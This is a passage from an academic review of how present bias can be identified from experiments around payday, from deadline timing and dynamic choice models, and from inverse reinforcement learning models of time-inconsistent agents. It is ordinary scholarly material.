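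An observer with data on spending, wealth and the curvature of utility could estimate β and δ directly, but few studies collect all three. Dean and Sautmann also conjecture that people who discount heavily save less and so have a higher MRS on average. If so, an observer with many observations might at least be able to rank people by patience.

### Expecting more money soon

The proof that greater patience about future dates reveals present bias assumes that people's finances are not predictably improving. *Income Expectations, Limited Liquidity, and Anomalies in Intertemporal Choice* (Epper, 2017) examines the case where they are, assuming that people discount at a constant rate, cannot borrow and prefer steady spending.

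Suppose a woman with log utility and a δ of 1 earns 2 this month and expects to earn 4 every month after that. She would like to spend some of next month's income now, but nobody will lend to her. An extra dollar is worth 1/2 to her today and 1/4 next month, so she needs two dollars next month to give up one today. Between next month and any later month, she would trade dollars one for one. A standard pair of price lists would give her a β of 0.5, although she has no present bias.

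She would also ask for two dollars to wait a full year. Expressed as a constant monthly rate, her discounting is 50% over one month but less than 6% over twelve. Psychologists describe this falling rate with a hyperbolic curve. When next month comes, she will still trade dollars one for one, so she will not reverse any plan. A woman who expects her income to fall can usually save in advance, so her answers need not show this falling rate. If she cannot save enough, her discount rate will seem to rise with the delay, as it does for a substantial minority of people in many studies.

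How often this matters depends on how many subjects are short of cash. O'Donoghue and Rabin doubt that most of them face a relevant constraint. But in Swiss surveys that Epper cites, 45% of university students described themselves as short of cash, compared with 10% of the general population. Many experiments use students, and people who need money are probably the most likely to sign up for a paid study.

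### Before and after payday

Comparing people before and after payday is a natural test, because those about to be paid expect more money soon. In *Poverty and Economic Decision-Making*, Carvalho, Meier and Wang (2016) recruited 3,821 Americans with household incomes of $40,000 or less across two studies, and randomly assigned each person to a survey that opened about a week before payday or shortly after it. The groups surveyed before payday had a median balance in checking and savings accounts about a third lower than the groups surveyed after. Their median spending over the past week was 20% lower in one study and 33% lower in the other.

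In the first study, Carvalho and colleagues had 1,060 people divide $500 between an earlier and a later cheque, with the earlier one posted either that day or in four weeks. When it was posted that day rather than in four weeks, people surveyed before payday put about $5.30 more into it, and people surveyed after payday put in about $5.30 less. The $10.60 gap is only 2% of the budget, but it is statistically clear and looks like present bias. The two groups did not differ detectably in their long-run discount rates or in how they responded to interest.

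A shortage of money should not affect choices about when to work, unless it changes people's preferences or self-control. Carvalho and colleagues therefore asked 1,025 people to choose between a shorter survey due within 5 days and a 30-minute one due within 35 days, and then repeated the question with both deadlines 85 days later. People surveyed before payday and those surveyed after it were both present-biased, with a monthly discount rate 9 percentage points higher when the shorter survey was due soon. But this difference was no larger in the before-payday group, and the estimates are consistent with an increase of at most about 2 points. Carvalho and colleagues conclude that a shortage of money, rather than weaker self-control, probably explains the answers about cash.

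Their conclusion is reasonable, but some details don't quite fit it. The apparent present bias before payday was statistically significant among people without a credit card, who presumably found it harder to borrow. Among people with a card it was half as large and not significant, but the two estimates did not differ significantly. The median person in the before-payday group finished the survey a day and a half before payday, so a cheque posted that day may often have arrived after the shortage was over. The effort task may also have missed some present bias in both groups, because a survey due within five days is not quite immediate work.

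The shortage that Carvalho and colleagues studied was also brief, and people knew when it would end. A family that has been poor for years, or has just lost its income without warning, might respond differently.

### Losing money without being poorer

Haushofer and Fehr (2019), in *Negative Income Shocks Increase Discount Rates*, tested whether a sudden loss affects people beyond leaving them with less money. They gave 148 men in Zurich either a high or a low starting sum, and all of them then earned more money by counting zeros in tables. After about 35 minutes, half of the men who had started with the high sum lost roughly 13 Swiss francs. Their average earnings then matched those of the men who had started with the low sum and lost nothing, so a difference in money could not explain any difference between these two groups.

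The men who had lost money had an average β of 0.75, compared with 0.89 for those who had been poor throughout. Men who stayed rich and men who stayed poor did not differ significantly. Haushofer and Fehr conclude that shocks, rather than low income, make people more present-biased. If so, a sudden loss of money could change how a person discounts as well as what she can afford, and an observer who attributed all of her impatience to her budget would underestimate her present bias.

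The evidence for this is weak. The difference in β only just reached statistical significance, and the earliest payment came the next day. In the Nairobi experiment described in the last section, delaying the earliest payment by a few hours removed almost all present bias. The loss may therefore have affected something other than present bias, and Haushofer and Fehr suggest that it could have made the future seem riskier.

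### When a shortage makes people choose to wait

A shortage can also make people look more patient. In *Patience Across Payday*, Dykstra (2024) gave 1,229 monthly-paid Americans a 1% chance of winning $50. They chose whether to receive any winnings on a future payday or three weeks later, when money often runs low. Both dates were at least a month away, so present bias could not favour either one.

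About 35% of people asked the day after payday chose the later date. The share was 11.8 percentage points higher among those asked eight days before payday, when people were also most likely to describe themselves as low on cash (68%, compared with 57% just after payday). Dykstra thinks being short of money reminded people that they would be short again, so they protected the $50 from their own earlier spending. She had predicted that more people would choose the later date when asked before payday, but the increase was statistically significant on only one of the four days she tested. She had also expected a larger effect among people with low incomes, but did not find one.

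Having a little more cash made people in rural Kenya more willing to wait for money. *Structuring cash transfers* (Kansikas, Mani and Niehaus, 2026) studied 513 households that were due to receive about $1,000 from the charity GiveDirectly. Each household first got a $35 test payment, either four weeks or four days before choosing when the rest should come. Those paid four days before had about $6 more in unspent cash and were 13.6 percentage points more likely to postpone at least part of the transfer.

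The two results are compatible if people want money to arrive when they expect to need it. Dykstra's later date fell near the end of a pay cycle, when many people run out of money. For a Kenyan household struggling with bills in January, a transfer in February was more useful than one in June. In both cases, an observer who measured patience by willingness to wait would have mistaken a change in people's circumstances for a difference in preferences.

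### Does scarcity itself impair decisions?

The psychologist Eldar Shafir and the economist Sendhil Mullainathan have argued that scarcity occupies people's minds and leaves them less able to think. If so, choices made during a shortage are poor evidence of preferences even when the observer knows exactly what the person could afford. The best-known evidence is a 2013 study in which Mani and colleagues tested Indian sugarcane farmers before and after harvest. One task was to count the digits in a number such as 888 while resisting the urge to answer "eight". The farmers took about 19% longer before harvest, when they were poorer.

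Carvalho and colleagues gave the same kind of task to 2,723 people, some before payday and some after, and found almost no difference in performance. Their study could have detected an effect a tenth as large as the one found in the farmers. The people surveyed before payday reported worrying more about money but performed as well as the others. The same was true of those who lived from paycheck to paycheck or could not easily raise $2,000 in an emergency.

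They also measured the quality of choices directly, using the two-account task and the efficiency index that Choi and colleagues used in the Netherlands. Among 1,119 people, the average score was 0.85 both before and after payday, so an observer has no reason to treat choices made just before payday as less consistent than those made just after.

This is strong evidence against the idea that any shortage of money impairs thinking, but it does not show what happens when a shortage is long or its end is uncertain. The harvest cycle is much longer than a pay cycle, although limited data suggest that the farmers' spending fell less before harvest than the Americans' did before payday. In Kenya, Kansikas and colleagues found that households that had received cash more recently did slightly better on most cognitive measures, but the estimates were too imprecise to show whether the cash made a difference.

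### Choosing a design

Each method of separating a shortage of money from present bias rules out only some explanations. The table includes the front-end delay, which Dykstra used to put even the earlier payment in the future.

| Design | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Front-end delay | Present bias, if the delay is long enough | A shortage that lasts beyond the delay, or one that people expect later |
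| Effort tasks | A shortage of money, or a bank's interest rate, as the direct cause | A shortage of time, or changes to other chores |
| Random timing around payday | Lasting differences between the people compared | Whether the shortage limits what people can afford or changes their preferences |
| Savings and shocks measured over several weeks | Narrow bracketing and free credit, if answers vary with finances | The size of β |
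| Random cash transfers | Narrow bracketing, if answers change | Whether the money relieved a shortage or changed preferences |

Combining designs can rule out more explanations than using one alone. Suppose the woman who took 100 dollars today answers the same question again just after payday. She also plans how much tedious work to do on a later day, then decides again when that day comes. If she takes the 100 dollars only before payday and does the work as planned, she was probably short of money. If she takes the 100 dollars both times and puts off the work, present bias is the better explanation.

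## What behaviour over time can reveal about present bias

An observer who cannot run an experiment has to rely on records of what people did, such as the day they paid a fine or the year they left school. These records often cover bigger stakes and far more people than an experiment can, but the observer does not choose the dates or the rewards. A man who files his tax return on the last evening may be present-biased, or he may have had no free weekend in the month before.

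### Any discount factor fits the record

Economists usually study such records with a dynamic discrete choice model. In each period a person is in some state, such as healthy or ill, and picks one of a few actions. The action gives her immediate utility and affects her next state. A random shock, which she knows but the observer does not, also makes each action more or less attractive in that period.

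Economists commonly assume that the shocks follow an extreme value distribution, because the log odds of choosing one action over another then equal the difference between the values of the two actions. Suppose a woman decides each year whether to have a health check, and set the immediate utility of skipping it to 0. Then

ln(p/(1 − p)) = u + βδ(V₁ − V₀),

where p is the probability that she goes, u is the immediate utility of going, and V₁ and V₀ are what she can expect from the future if she goes and if she doesn't.

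If she goes half the time, the left side is 0. Suppose going raises her utility next year by 4 units. Then the check must lower her utility today by 4 units if βδ is 1, or by 2 units if βδ is 0.5. A patient woman who strongly dislikes health checks therefore behaves the same way as an impatient woman who mildly dislikes them.

The economist John Rust showed in 1994 that choices do not identify the discount factor in models like this, and Magnac and Thesmar worked out in 2002 how much the data leave undetermined. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov, 2020) extends the result to sophisticated people with present bias. In the proof, the observer picks any β and δ and works backwards from the last period. That period has no future to consider, so the log odds give the immediate utilities, which the observer uses to calculate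 the value of entering the last period in each state. One period earlier, the observer discounts those values using the chosen β and δ, and attributes whatever the future does not explain to immediate utility. Repeating this back to the first period produces utilities that match every choice probability exactly.

Since this works for every β and δ, a good fit is not evidence for any particular values. Abbring and Daljord (2018) point out in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* that many researchers fix the discount factor at a plausible value such as 0.95. That may be harmless when studying something else, but it assumes the answer when the question is how much people care about the future.

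### A shift that behaviour cannot reveal

Even an observer who knew the discount factor could not recover the utilities without assuming that skipping the check is worth 0. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, explains why, and proves that the dynamic discrete choice model from economics is the same as maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), a standard form of IRL in machine learning. Economists attribute the randomness in people's choices to unseen shocks, while machine learning researchers attribute it to a bonus that the agent gets for varying its actions, but both lead to the Boltzmann-rational rule with the same probabilities.

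Take an agent with ordinary discounting, so that β is 1. Let r(s, a) be its reward for action a in state s, let s′ be the state that comes next, and let Φ be any function that assigns a number to each state. The reward

r(s, a) + Φ(s) − δE[Φ(s′)]

produces exactly the same behaviour as r. Under the new reward, the value of being in the next state rises by Φ(s′), and the last term cancels that gain in advance. Only Φ(s) remains. It raises the value of every action in state s by the same amount, so the agent has no reason to choose differently.

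For example, suppose δ is 0.9. An observer could add 10 to the reward for everything a person does while employed, and subtract 9 from the reward for any action that is certain to leave her employed next period. The 10 she will get next period is worth 9 to her now, so the two changes cancel. Machine learning researchers call this potential shaping, and Ng and colleagues described it in 1999 as a way to change a reward without changing the best behaviour. Magnac and Thesmar showed that it is the only ambiguity left once the observer knows the discount factor and how actions lead from one state to another.

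The ambiguity does no harm while the world stays the same. But suppose an employer closes, and an action that used to lead to a job no longer does. The altered reward still deducts 9 for that action, even though the 10 will never arrive, so the observer will overestimate how much people avoid it.

Economists usually remove the ambiguity by assuming a value for the reward of one action in every state, as the example did with skipping the check. Rust's well-known study of when to replace bus engines does this for replacement, since the cost of a new engine need not be estimated from behaviour. Kang rightly stresses that this assumption does not restrict which choices the model can explain, but the assumption can still be wrong. If skipping a check feels worse to a woman who is ill than to one who is well, a model that sets both rewards to 0 will fit their past choices perfectly but may mispredict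 how they would respond to a change.

Some machine learning researchers try to learn the split between reward and shaping instead of specifying it. Adversarial IRL, introduced by Fu and colleagues in 2017, trains a classifier to tell an expert's behaviour from an imitator's and builds the shaping term into the classifier. Kang shows that even when training succeeds perfectly and each action in a given state always leads to the same next state, the classifier learns only how likely the expert is to take each action. To infer the reward from those probabilities, the observer has to assume, among other things, that the reward depends only on the state, not on the action.

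### Waiting for an easy day

The backwards proof lets a person's utilities change from one period to the next, so an observer might learn more from a task that stays the same. In *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices*, Heidhues and Strack (2021) examine this possibility for tasks with a deadline, such as paying a parking fine. Earlier researchers had treated finishing close to a deadline as a sign of present bias. One study classified people who chose their health plan near the deadline as procrastinators.

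In Heidhues and Strack's model, a person can do a task once, on any day up to a deadline, and incurs a penalty if she never does it. The task's unpleasantness varies from day to day. Each morning she learns how unpleasant it would be that day, but for future days she knows only the probability distribution, which is the same every day. Heidhues and Strack also assume that the observer knows the exact probability that she finishes on each day if she has not finished already, which no real observer does.

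Suppose δ is 1, which is reasonable over a few weeks, and she foresees her own behaviour. Let Wₜ be the cost she can expect if she starts day t with the task still undone. On day t she acts if the task costs her less than βWₜ₊₁, the discounted cost of leaving it until tomorrow. If she does so with probability pₜ, then

Wₜ = pₜ × (average cost when she acts) + (1 − pₜ) × Wₜ₊₁.

Since she acts only when the cost is below βWₜ₊₁, the average cost in the first term is also below Wₜ₊₁, so Wₜ cannot be higher than Wₜ₊₁. The expected cost of an undone task therefore rises as the deadline approaches, and she becomes willing to act at higher and higher costs.

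This argument also holds when β is 1. The model predicts a last-minute rush even for a perfectly patient person, who becomes more likely to act as the deadline nears because she has fewer chances left of an easy day. Heidhues and Strack prove the same for naive and partly naive people, for any δ, and for pleasant tasks.

The model also implies that a sophisticated person never wants to commit to an earlier deadline, however present-biased she is, because extra days give her more chances of an easy day. An observer would therefore learn nothing about her β from seeing her refuse a shorter deadline.

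### Any rising pattern fits any β

A two-day version shows why the record cannot separate patience from cost. A woman can fill in a form today or tomorrow, and if she does neither, she faces a penalty of 10 the day after. Each day the form costs her 1 with probability 50%, 6 with probability 25% and 12 with probability 25%. She has no present bias (β = 1). Tomorrow she will fill it in if it costs 1 or 6, since both are less than the penalty. Leaving it until tomorrow therefore costs her 4.5 on average (half of 1, a quarter of 6 and a quarter of 10), so she fills it in today only if it costs 1. She has a 50% chance of finishing today and, if she doesn't, a 75% chance of finishing tomorrow.

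A second woman has a β of 0.5, and her form costs 1, 4 or 12 with the same probabilities as the first woman's. Tomorrow the penalty will count as only 5, so she will fill in the form if it costs 1 or 4. Leaving it until tomorrow costs 4 on average, which counts as 2 today, so today she fills it in only if it costs 1. Like the first woman, she has a 50% chance of filling it in today and, if she doesn't, a 75% chance tomorrow. Whether she is naive or sophisticated makes no difference, because either way she correctly predicts what she will do tomorrow.

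Only the middle cost changed, from 6 to 4. Heidhues and Strack prove that such a change is always possible if the probability of finishing never falls from one day to the next. For any β and δ, some distribution of costs reproduces those probabilities exactly, whether the person is fully sophisticated or fully naive. When the probability rises from 50% to 75%, a quarter of the possible costs must lie between the highest cost she would accept on the first day and the highest she would accept on the second. The record does not show where in that gap they lie, so the observer can place them to fit any β.

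Even if an observer knows the task's average cost and how much it varies, but not how heavily the penalty weighs on the person, any rising pattern is still consistent with someone who is perfectly patient and has no present bias. Evidence against this explanation would have to come from finer features of the cost distribution, such as whether unusually bad days are more common than unusually good ones. Observers rarely know this about a person's paperwork.

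### When the assumed distribution decides the answer

Researchers estimate β from deadlines by assuming a particular shape for the distribution of costs. Heidhues and Strack give two examples of how this can go wrong.

In one example, a person has 30 days to pay a parking fine and δ is 1. One version of her has a β of 1, while the other has a β of 0.8, is sophisticated, and has costs that are typically lower but more variable. Both cost distributions are log-normal. Each version pays on the last day with a probability of just above 73%, and their probabilities differ by less than half a percentage point on every day. An observer would need data on a very large number of fines to tell the two versions apart.

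In the second example, a person has five days to do a task, and her β and δ are both 1. Her payoff from doing it is equally likely to be anywhere in a certain range. An observer knows the payoff's mean and standard deviation, knows that δ is 1, and sees the exact probability that she finishes on each day, but guesses the wrong shape for the payoff distribution.

| Shape the observer assumes | Best-fitting β if naive | Best-fitting β if sophisticated |
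|---|---|---|
| Uniform (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Normal | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Logistic | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Laplace | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Extreme value | 0.56 | 0.57 |

All four wrong guesses make a person without present bias look substantially biased, and the error is hard to detect from the fit. With the normal distribution, the squared distance between the predicted and the true probabilities is only about 0.002. An observer who compared the four and kept the best-fitting one would conclude that the person is naive, with a β of 0.82. That figure would seem plausible because it is close to Augenblick and Rabin's experimental estimate.

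More data does not always improve the estimates. When Heidhues and Strack lengthened the task to 30 or 60 days, the estimates stayed well below 1. In another variant, where the person was naive and had a true β of 0.9, adding days beyond a certain point moved the estimates further from the truth. The logistic row is relevant to machine learning researchers because a Boltzmann-rational agent choosing between two actions behaves as if a logistic error were added to the difference between their values.

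None of this suggests that present bias is rare. Heidhues and Strack say it may still be a major reason people finish tasks at the last minute.

### Asking what the unfinished task is worth

One remedy is to ask people about the task before they have done it. With a tax return, the observer could ask a person on several days how much she would pay to have someone else file it immediately and without any trouble. Her answers show how burdensome she expects the unfinished task to be. The amount should change faster as the deadline approaches if she has been waiting for an easy day than if she is delaying because she is impatient.

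The question also avoids the arbitrage problem that affects price lists, because she does not have to compare money on different dates. But it works only if money is worth the same to her each time she answers, which will not be the case if she runs short before payday.

Even if the answers are perfect, the observer needs many of them. Heidhues and Strack returned to the five-day task and worked out which values of β would fit the answers, assuming that the person was sophisticated and that money had linear utility. With δ known to be 1, β could still be anything from 0.82 to 1.28, a range that includes both strong present bias and its opposite. With 20 days of answers, β was tightly identified if the observer knew δ, but otherwise a β of 0.84 was still possible.

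### Varying one cost at a time

Real tasks often have several deadlines, with a further penalty for missing each one. The probability of finishing then rises before each deadline and drops just after it, so Heidhues and Strack's proof no longer applies directly. Heffetz, O'Donoghue and Schneider had studied parking tickets in New York City, and their paper *A Note on the Identification of Present Bias and Forgetting* (2023) examines whether the extra deadlines help to identify present bias.

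Heffetz and colleagues simulated a person with no present bias who faces deadlines on days 20, 40 and 60 and an extra penalty of 20 for missing each. They then gave her present bias, with a β of 0.8, and adjusted her effort costs to bring her behaviour as close as possible to the original. Reducing the range of costs by about a quarter was almost enough to restore it. The match was not perfect, so unlimited data would distinguish the two people, but Heffetz and colleagues judge the differences too small to be useful in practice. They also made the observer's task easier by assuming a simple cost formula with only two adjustable numbers.

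Forgetting is another explanation for delay. It can produce a distinctive pattern, because the probability of finishing may fall during the long stretches between deadlines as people forget the task. But a mix of prompt and slow people can produce the same pattern. If the prompt people finish in the first week, only the slow ones remain, and the average probability of finishing falls even though nobody has forgotten.

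Heffetz and colleagues think the underlying mistake is to treat an approaching deadline as an experiment, because it changes the value of waiting for an easy day at the same time as everything else. They recommend looking for a change that affects behaviour through only one channel. In their New York data, the city had changed when it sent reminder letters, which should affect only people who have forgotten their tickets. An equivalent test for present bias would need effort and money to vary independently. A present-biased person should react more strongly to extra trouble today than to an equivalent increase in a penalty she will pay later. This is hard to test because an observer can rarely see how much trouble it was to pay, even though the penalty is printed on the ticket.

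### Variables that matter only later

Economists more often rely on an exclusion restriction, the assumption that some observed variable changes the future consequences of a choice but not its immediate payoff. For example, a study of textbook purchases used the price at which students expected to resell the book. The expected resale price doesn't change what a student pays today or how much the book helps her, so if it affects whether she buys, she must care about the future.

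Suppose two groups of students are alike except that one can resell the book next term for an amount worth 2 units of utility. If the log odds of buying are 1.6 higher in that group, then βδ × 2 = 1.6, so βδ is 0.8. This comparison cannot separate β from δ, because both apply to everything that happens next term. Suppose a third group can resell for the same amount, but only after two terms, and its log odds of buying are 1.44 higher than those of the group that cannot resell. Then βδ² is 0.72, so δ is 0.72 / 0.8, or 0.9, and β is 0.8 / 0.9, or about 0.89.

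In most real settings the calculation is harder, because a person makes further choices in between, and what she expects from the future depends on what she expects to do. Abbring and Daljord show that, under ordinary discounting, each exclusion restriction gives an equation in which the discount factor δ is the only unknown, but the equation is not linear and may have several solutions. One restriction therefore narrows δ to a short list of values but does not always determine it, although many applied researchers have assumed that it does. Some data are inconsistent with every value on the list, which shows that the restriction, or something else in the model, is false.

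For a sophisticated person with present bias, Abbring and colleagues show that two restrictions and at least three periods usually reduce β and δ to a finite list of pairs. But the estimates are likely to be poor. In the textbook example, an error of 0.1 in the third group's log odds could put β anywhere from 0.83 to 0.96, while βδ would stay at 0.8. Abbring and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated a million people with a β of 0.8 and a δ of 0.5 over three periods. Their method recovered both numbers from the exact choice probabilities, but when they applied it to the simulated choices in 100 separate samples, the estimates were spread along the curve on which βδ equals 0.4. An economist who fitted a model without present bias to these data would have found a δ of 0.40 and had little reason to suspect that the model was wrong.

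Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov conclude that exclusion restrictions are an indirect way to detect present bias, because the equations reflect preference reversals only faintly. Abbring and Iskhakov posted the paper in 2025, five years after Daljord's death. They left out its estimates of present bias among margarine buyers because they no longer had access to the data. Daljord and two colleagues had earlier analysed the same purchases assuming ordinary discounting, and estimated a weekly δ of 0.41. Taken literally, this means shoppers give next month less than 3% of the weight they give this week. It seems more likely that they were not thinking about future margarine prices at all.

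### The mammography study

In 2015 Hanming Fang and Yang Wang published the first detailed attempt to identify present bias and naivety together from choices of this kind, and applied it to women's decisions about whether to have a mammogram. The decision suits the method because the discomfort is immediate and the benefit comes later. Their approach requires variables that affect a woman's future health but not how she feels about the appointment. Any such variable is open to doubt. For instance, a woman who knows she is at high risk has more to gain from a mammogram, but she may also dread it more.

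Abbring and Daljord raised a more basic objection in a comment published in 2020. Fang and Wang had treated their model as a general system of nonlinear equations and argued that such a system almost always determines β, δ and the degree of naivety. Abbring and Daljord argued that this claim has no implications for whether the model is identified, and that the proof is incorrect and incomplete. Tsubota accepts the criticism in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting* (2021), as do other economists who have since worked on the problem.

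The criticism means that another combination of β, δ and naivety might explain the same decisions equally well, though it does not show that Fang and Wang's estimates are wrong. Abbring and colleagues think the model may well be identified, since their results cover a version of it in which women are fully sophisticated. But those results also suggest that separate estimates of β and δ would be imprecise, and they do not extend easily to people who are partly naive.

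### Using the end of the horizon

Some decisions have a known last date, such as retirement or the end of a course. If immediate utility does not change over time, a change in behaviour as the end approaches must come from having fewer periods left. Tsubota proves that such changes are enough to identify β and δ for sophisticated people, as long as certain pairs of actions or states have equal immediate utility. The data must also cover enough periods, which with three possible states means eight, or four if the observer has a suitable outside variable that people cannot influence.

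His simulations show that time preference is much harder to measure than taste. He gave 9,000 simulated people a β of 0.85 and followed them for 16 periods. The estimates of their immediate utilities were accurate to within about 3%, but the standard error on β was 0.16, so such a study could easily find no present bias.

Wang, Weiergraeber and Xiao (2023), in *Identification of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting*, need fewer periods of data because they study decisions in which one action ends the problem. A student who drops out has no further choices in the model, so her payoff from dropping out is the same whenever she does it. If her odds of staying change from one year to the next, the future value of staying must have changed. With data on the last three periods, they can identify β and δ for both naive and sophisticated people. For sophisticated people, any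 four consecutive periods are enough, which helps with decisions such as mortgages, where few datasets cover the last period.

A task with a deadline also has a last date, unchanging payoffs and an action that ends the problem, yet Heidhues and Strack prove that behaviour in such a task reveals nothing about β. The two results are compatible because Wang and colleagues assume that the observer knows the distribution of the random shocks, and Heidhues and Strack do not. Nearly every applied study makes this assumption, so it is easy to overlook, but the conclusions can depend heavily on it. Abbring and Daljord report a similar finding by Norets and Tang for people with ordinary discounting, which is that every δ between 0 and 1 remains possible if the observer assumes almost nothing about the shocks.

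### Committing in advance

The options available to people also change over time, often because of their earlier choices. *Identification of Intertemporal Preferences in History-Dependent Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Schiraldi and Levy, 2020) shows that such changes can identify an ordinary discount factor without an exclusion restriction on utility, as long as some option is occasionally unavailable and its availability depends on what happened at least two periods back. This approach is useful because observers can often see which options were available, but cannot see whether a variable affects immediate utility.

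To separate β from δ, Schiraldi and Levy need a more unusual option, which they call delayed commitment. Suppose a saver can lock her account immediately, or can sign today for a lock that begins in three months and leaves next month's choice open. Comparing how often people take each option serves the same purpose as a pair of price lists in an experiment, because β matters much more for the immediate lock than for the delayed one. Schiraldi and Levy point out that field experiments with commitment contracts typically offer one choice on one occasion, which is not enough to identify both β and δ. Few banks offer such accounts, so for now the method is more useful to people who design savings products than to those who analyse old records.

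### Bed nets and what people believe

Most of these methods assume that people forecast the future correctly, so an observer can estimate from the data how likely each outcome was and treat those estimates as what people expected. But a naive person is by definition wrong about her own future choices, and may be wrong about other things too.

Aprajit Mahajan, Christian Michel and Alessandro Tarozzi avoided part of this problem by asking people about their beliefs. They studied the demand for insecticide-treated bed nets in villages in Orissa, in eastern India. A family pays for a net now and benefits later, so a family that expects a larger benefit has more reason to buy. The researchers used families' beliefs as the excluded variable, assuming that they affect what a family expects from the future but not its immediate utility. According to Wang and colleagues, this allowed Mahajan and his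 colleagues to estimate time preferences separately for time-consistent, naive and sophisticated people, as well as the share of each type in the population.

The method relies on data from the last period of the decision and on the assumption about beliefs. A mother who is convinced that malaria is coming may feel relief on the night she hangs the net. If the model leaves out this immediate benefit, she will appear to care more about the future than she does. A shortage of cash may make her appear to care less about the future than she does, unless the model includes the family's cash among the states.

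## Algorithms that infer rewards from time-inconsistent behaviour

A family's decision about a bed net depends on its beliefs, its patience and its cash. Economists try to separate these by finding a variable that affects only one of them. Machine learning researchers have more often described many possible people, with different tastes, beliefs and biases, and calculated how likely each would be to behave as observed. Evans and colleagues did this for people with hyperbolic discounting, and much of the later work builds on their model.

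### A model of someone who gives in

The model simulates an agent walking around a small grid to find somewhere to eat. The agent is Boltzmann-rational, with errors that become rarer as α rises, and it values each action a by its expected utility, EU:

EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a)/(1 + kd) + average of EU(s′, a′, d + 1).

Here s is the agent's position, d is how many steps in the future the action lies (0 when the agent acts), and k sets how steeply the agent discounts. The first term is the discounted utility of the action. The second covers everything that follows, starting from the next position s′ and the next action a′.

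To calculate the second term, the agent has to predict its own next action. Naive and sophisticated agents differ only in how they make this prediction. The naive agent assumes that its later self will choose with a delay of d + 1, as if still discounting from today. The sophisticated agent correctly assumes that its later self will choose with a delay of 0.

The grid has two identical donut shops and a vegetarian café. The short route to the café passes the farther donut shop, and a longer route avoids it. Each place gives one utility on arrival and another a step later, so food can be tempting but a bad choice overall. Suppose donuts give 10 on arrival and −10 a step later, the café gives 0 and then 10, and k is 1. The farther donut shop is 3 steps from the start, and the café is 5 steps away by the short route and 7 by the long one.

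| Where she is deciding | Donuts at the farther shop | Café by the short route | Café by the long route |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.50 | 1.43 | 1.11 |
| At the donut shop's door | 5.00 | 2.50 | Not available |

If we ignore random errors for the moment, a naive woman expects to walk past the donut shop because she assumes that at the door she will still value the donuts at 0.50 and the café at 1.43, as she does now. She takes the short route, but at the door the donuts are worth 5.00 to her and the café 2.50, so she goes in. A sophisticated woman foresees this. She knows the short route would end in donuts, which are worth 0.50 to her now, so she takes the long route to the café. She also prefers the long route to visiting the nearer donut shop, which is 2 steps away and worth 0.83 to her.

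### Inferring the agent from its path

The observer sees only the path. Evans and colleagues describe each possible agent by its utilities, its beliefs about which places are open, its type (consistent, naive or sophisticated), its k and its α. They treat all values within set limits as equally likely beforehand. For each combination, a program calculates the probability that such an agent would have taken the observed path, then applies Bayes' rule:

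P(agent | path) ∝ P(path | agent) × P(agent).

The result is a joint posterior, which gives a probability for every combination of tastes, beliefs and biases. This is more useful than a single best guess because the explanations depend on one another. Suppose the agent passes up the nearer donut shop, heads for the café and ends up in the farther donut shop. If the agent knew what was open, either it makes many random errors or it is naive. If it is naive, it must like the café more than donuts, since it set out for the café, but not by enough to resist the donuts. If the observer doesn't know what the agent knew, another possibility is that the agent was unaware that the nearer shop was open.

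In the main test, the agent eats donuts on two occasions and takes the long route to the café on a third. Although the agent chose donuts more often, the algorithm gives a probability of 0.59 that it prefers the café, because the detour makes sense for someone avoiding temptation. A version that assumes no time inconsistency infers a preference for donuts and has to treat the detour as a random error.

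Evans and colleagues showed the same three paths to 50 people, and 54% (27 people) thought the agent preferred the café. The reported margin of 7 percentage points includes an even split. The result suggests that the paths are ambiguous to people, as they are to the algorithm, but it is weak evidence that people infer a preference for the café despite the donuts.

Two other experiments asked people to explain a single path. In one, 120 people who had already seen the agent go straight to the café twice gave their highest ratings to explanations about giving in to temptation or avoiding it. In the other, 71 people without that background wrote their own explanations and favoured mistaken beliefs and ordinary preferences over time inconsistency. The algorithm also ranked those explanations higher, because a hyperbolic discounter takes these paths only if its utilities fall in a narrow range.

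### What the test lacks

Nobody knows the true preferences of an agent in a drawing, so Evans and colleagues used human guesses as the standard for judging the algorithm. The algorithm could match those guesses and still be wrong. Evans and colleagues list a better standard and more realistic settings as priorities for later work.

The algorithm is also limited to the explanations its designers gave it. A woman who realized outside the donut shop that she couldn't afford the café would take the same path as the naive woman. Because the model doesn't include prices, the algorithm would attribute her turn to temptation, noise or ignorance.

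Adding one bias to the model can still prevent a serious error. In a 2017 blog post, Steinhardt and Evans describe Alice, who has nine days to do a tedious task and does it on the last. The work reduces her utility by 1 unit, and an observer tries to infer how much she values finishing. One algorithm assumes that she is rational apart from random errors. A rational person would do the task at once or never, so after six days of waiting this algorithm estimates a very high probability that finishing is worth less than 1 unit to her. When she does the work, it attributes the whole sequence to noise and returns to roughly its initial estimate. A second algorithm allows for hyperbolic discounting and never estimates a high probability that she doesn't care about finishing.

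The second algorithm does better here, but the example also assumes that the work is equally unpleasant every day. Neither algorithm can allow for the possibility that Alice was waiting for an easier day. Heidhues and Strack showed that such waiting can produce any last-minute rush, even without present bias.

### Two systems in one person

*Reinforcement learning and inverse reinforcement learning with system 1 and system 2* (2019) models temptation without hyperbolic discounting. Its agent has an impulsive system and a reflective one, each with its own reward function and constant discount rate. The agent maximises the reflective reward minus a penalty for self-control, which is proportional to the impulsive reward the agent gives up.

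For example, suppose a donut has an impulsive reward of 1 and a reflective reward of −1, while a kale smoothie has an impulsive reward of 0 and a reflective reward of 1. The agent values each snack at its reflective reward, minus 3 for each unit of impulsive reward given up by choosing it. For a snack now, the donut is worth −1 and the smoothie 1 − 3 = −2, so the agent eats the donut. For a snack tomorrow, the agent discounts reflective rewards to 99% of their size and impulsive rewards to 60%. The donut is then worth −0.99 and the smoothie 0.99 − 1.8 = −0.81, so the agent orders the smoothie.

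The experiment used 50 simulated walks through a grid containing both snacks. Standard IRL was given the true discount rates but still inferred that the agent liked donuts, because the agent ate the donut when it started nearby. An assistant using that inferred reward would give the agent a donut rather than nothing, which would leave the agent worse off as measured by its reflective reward. IRL with the correct two-system model inferred that only the impulsive system favoured donuts.

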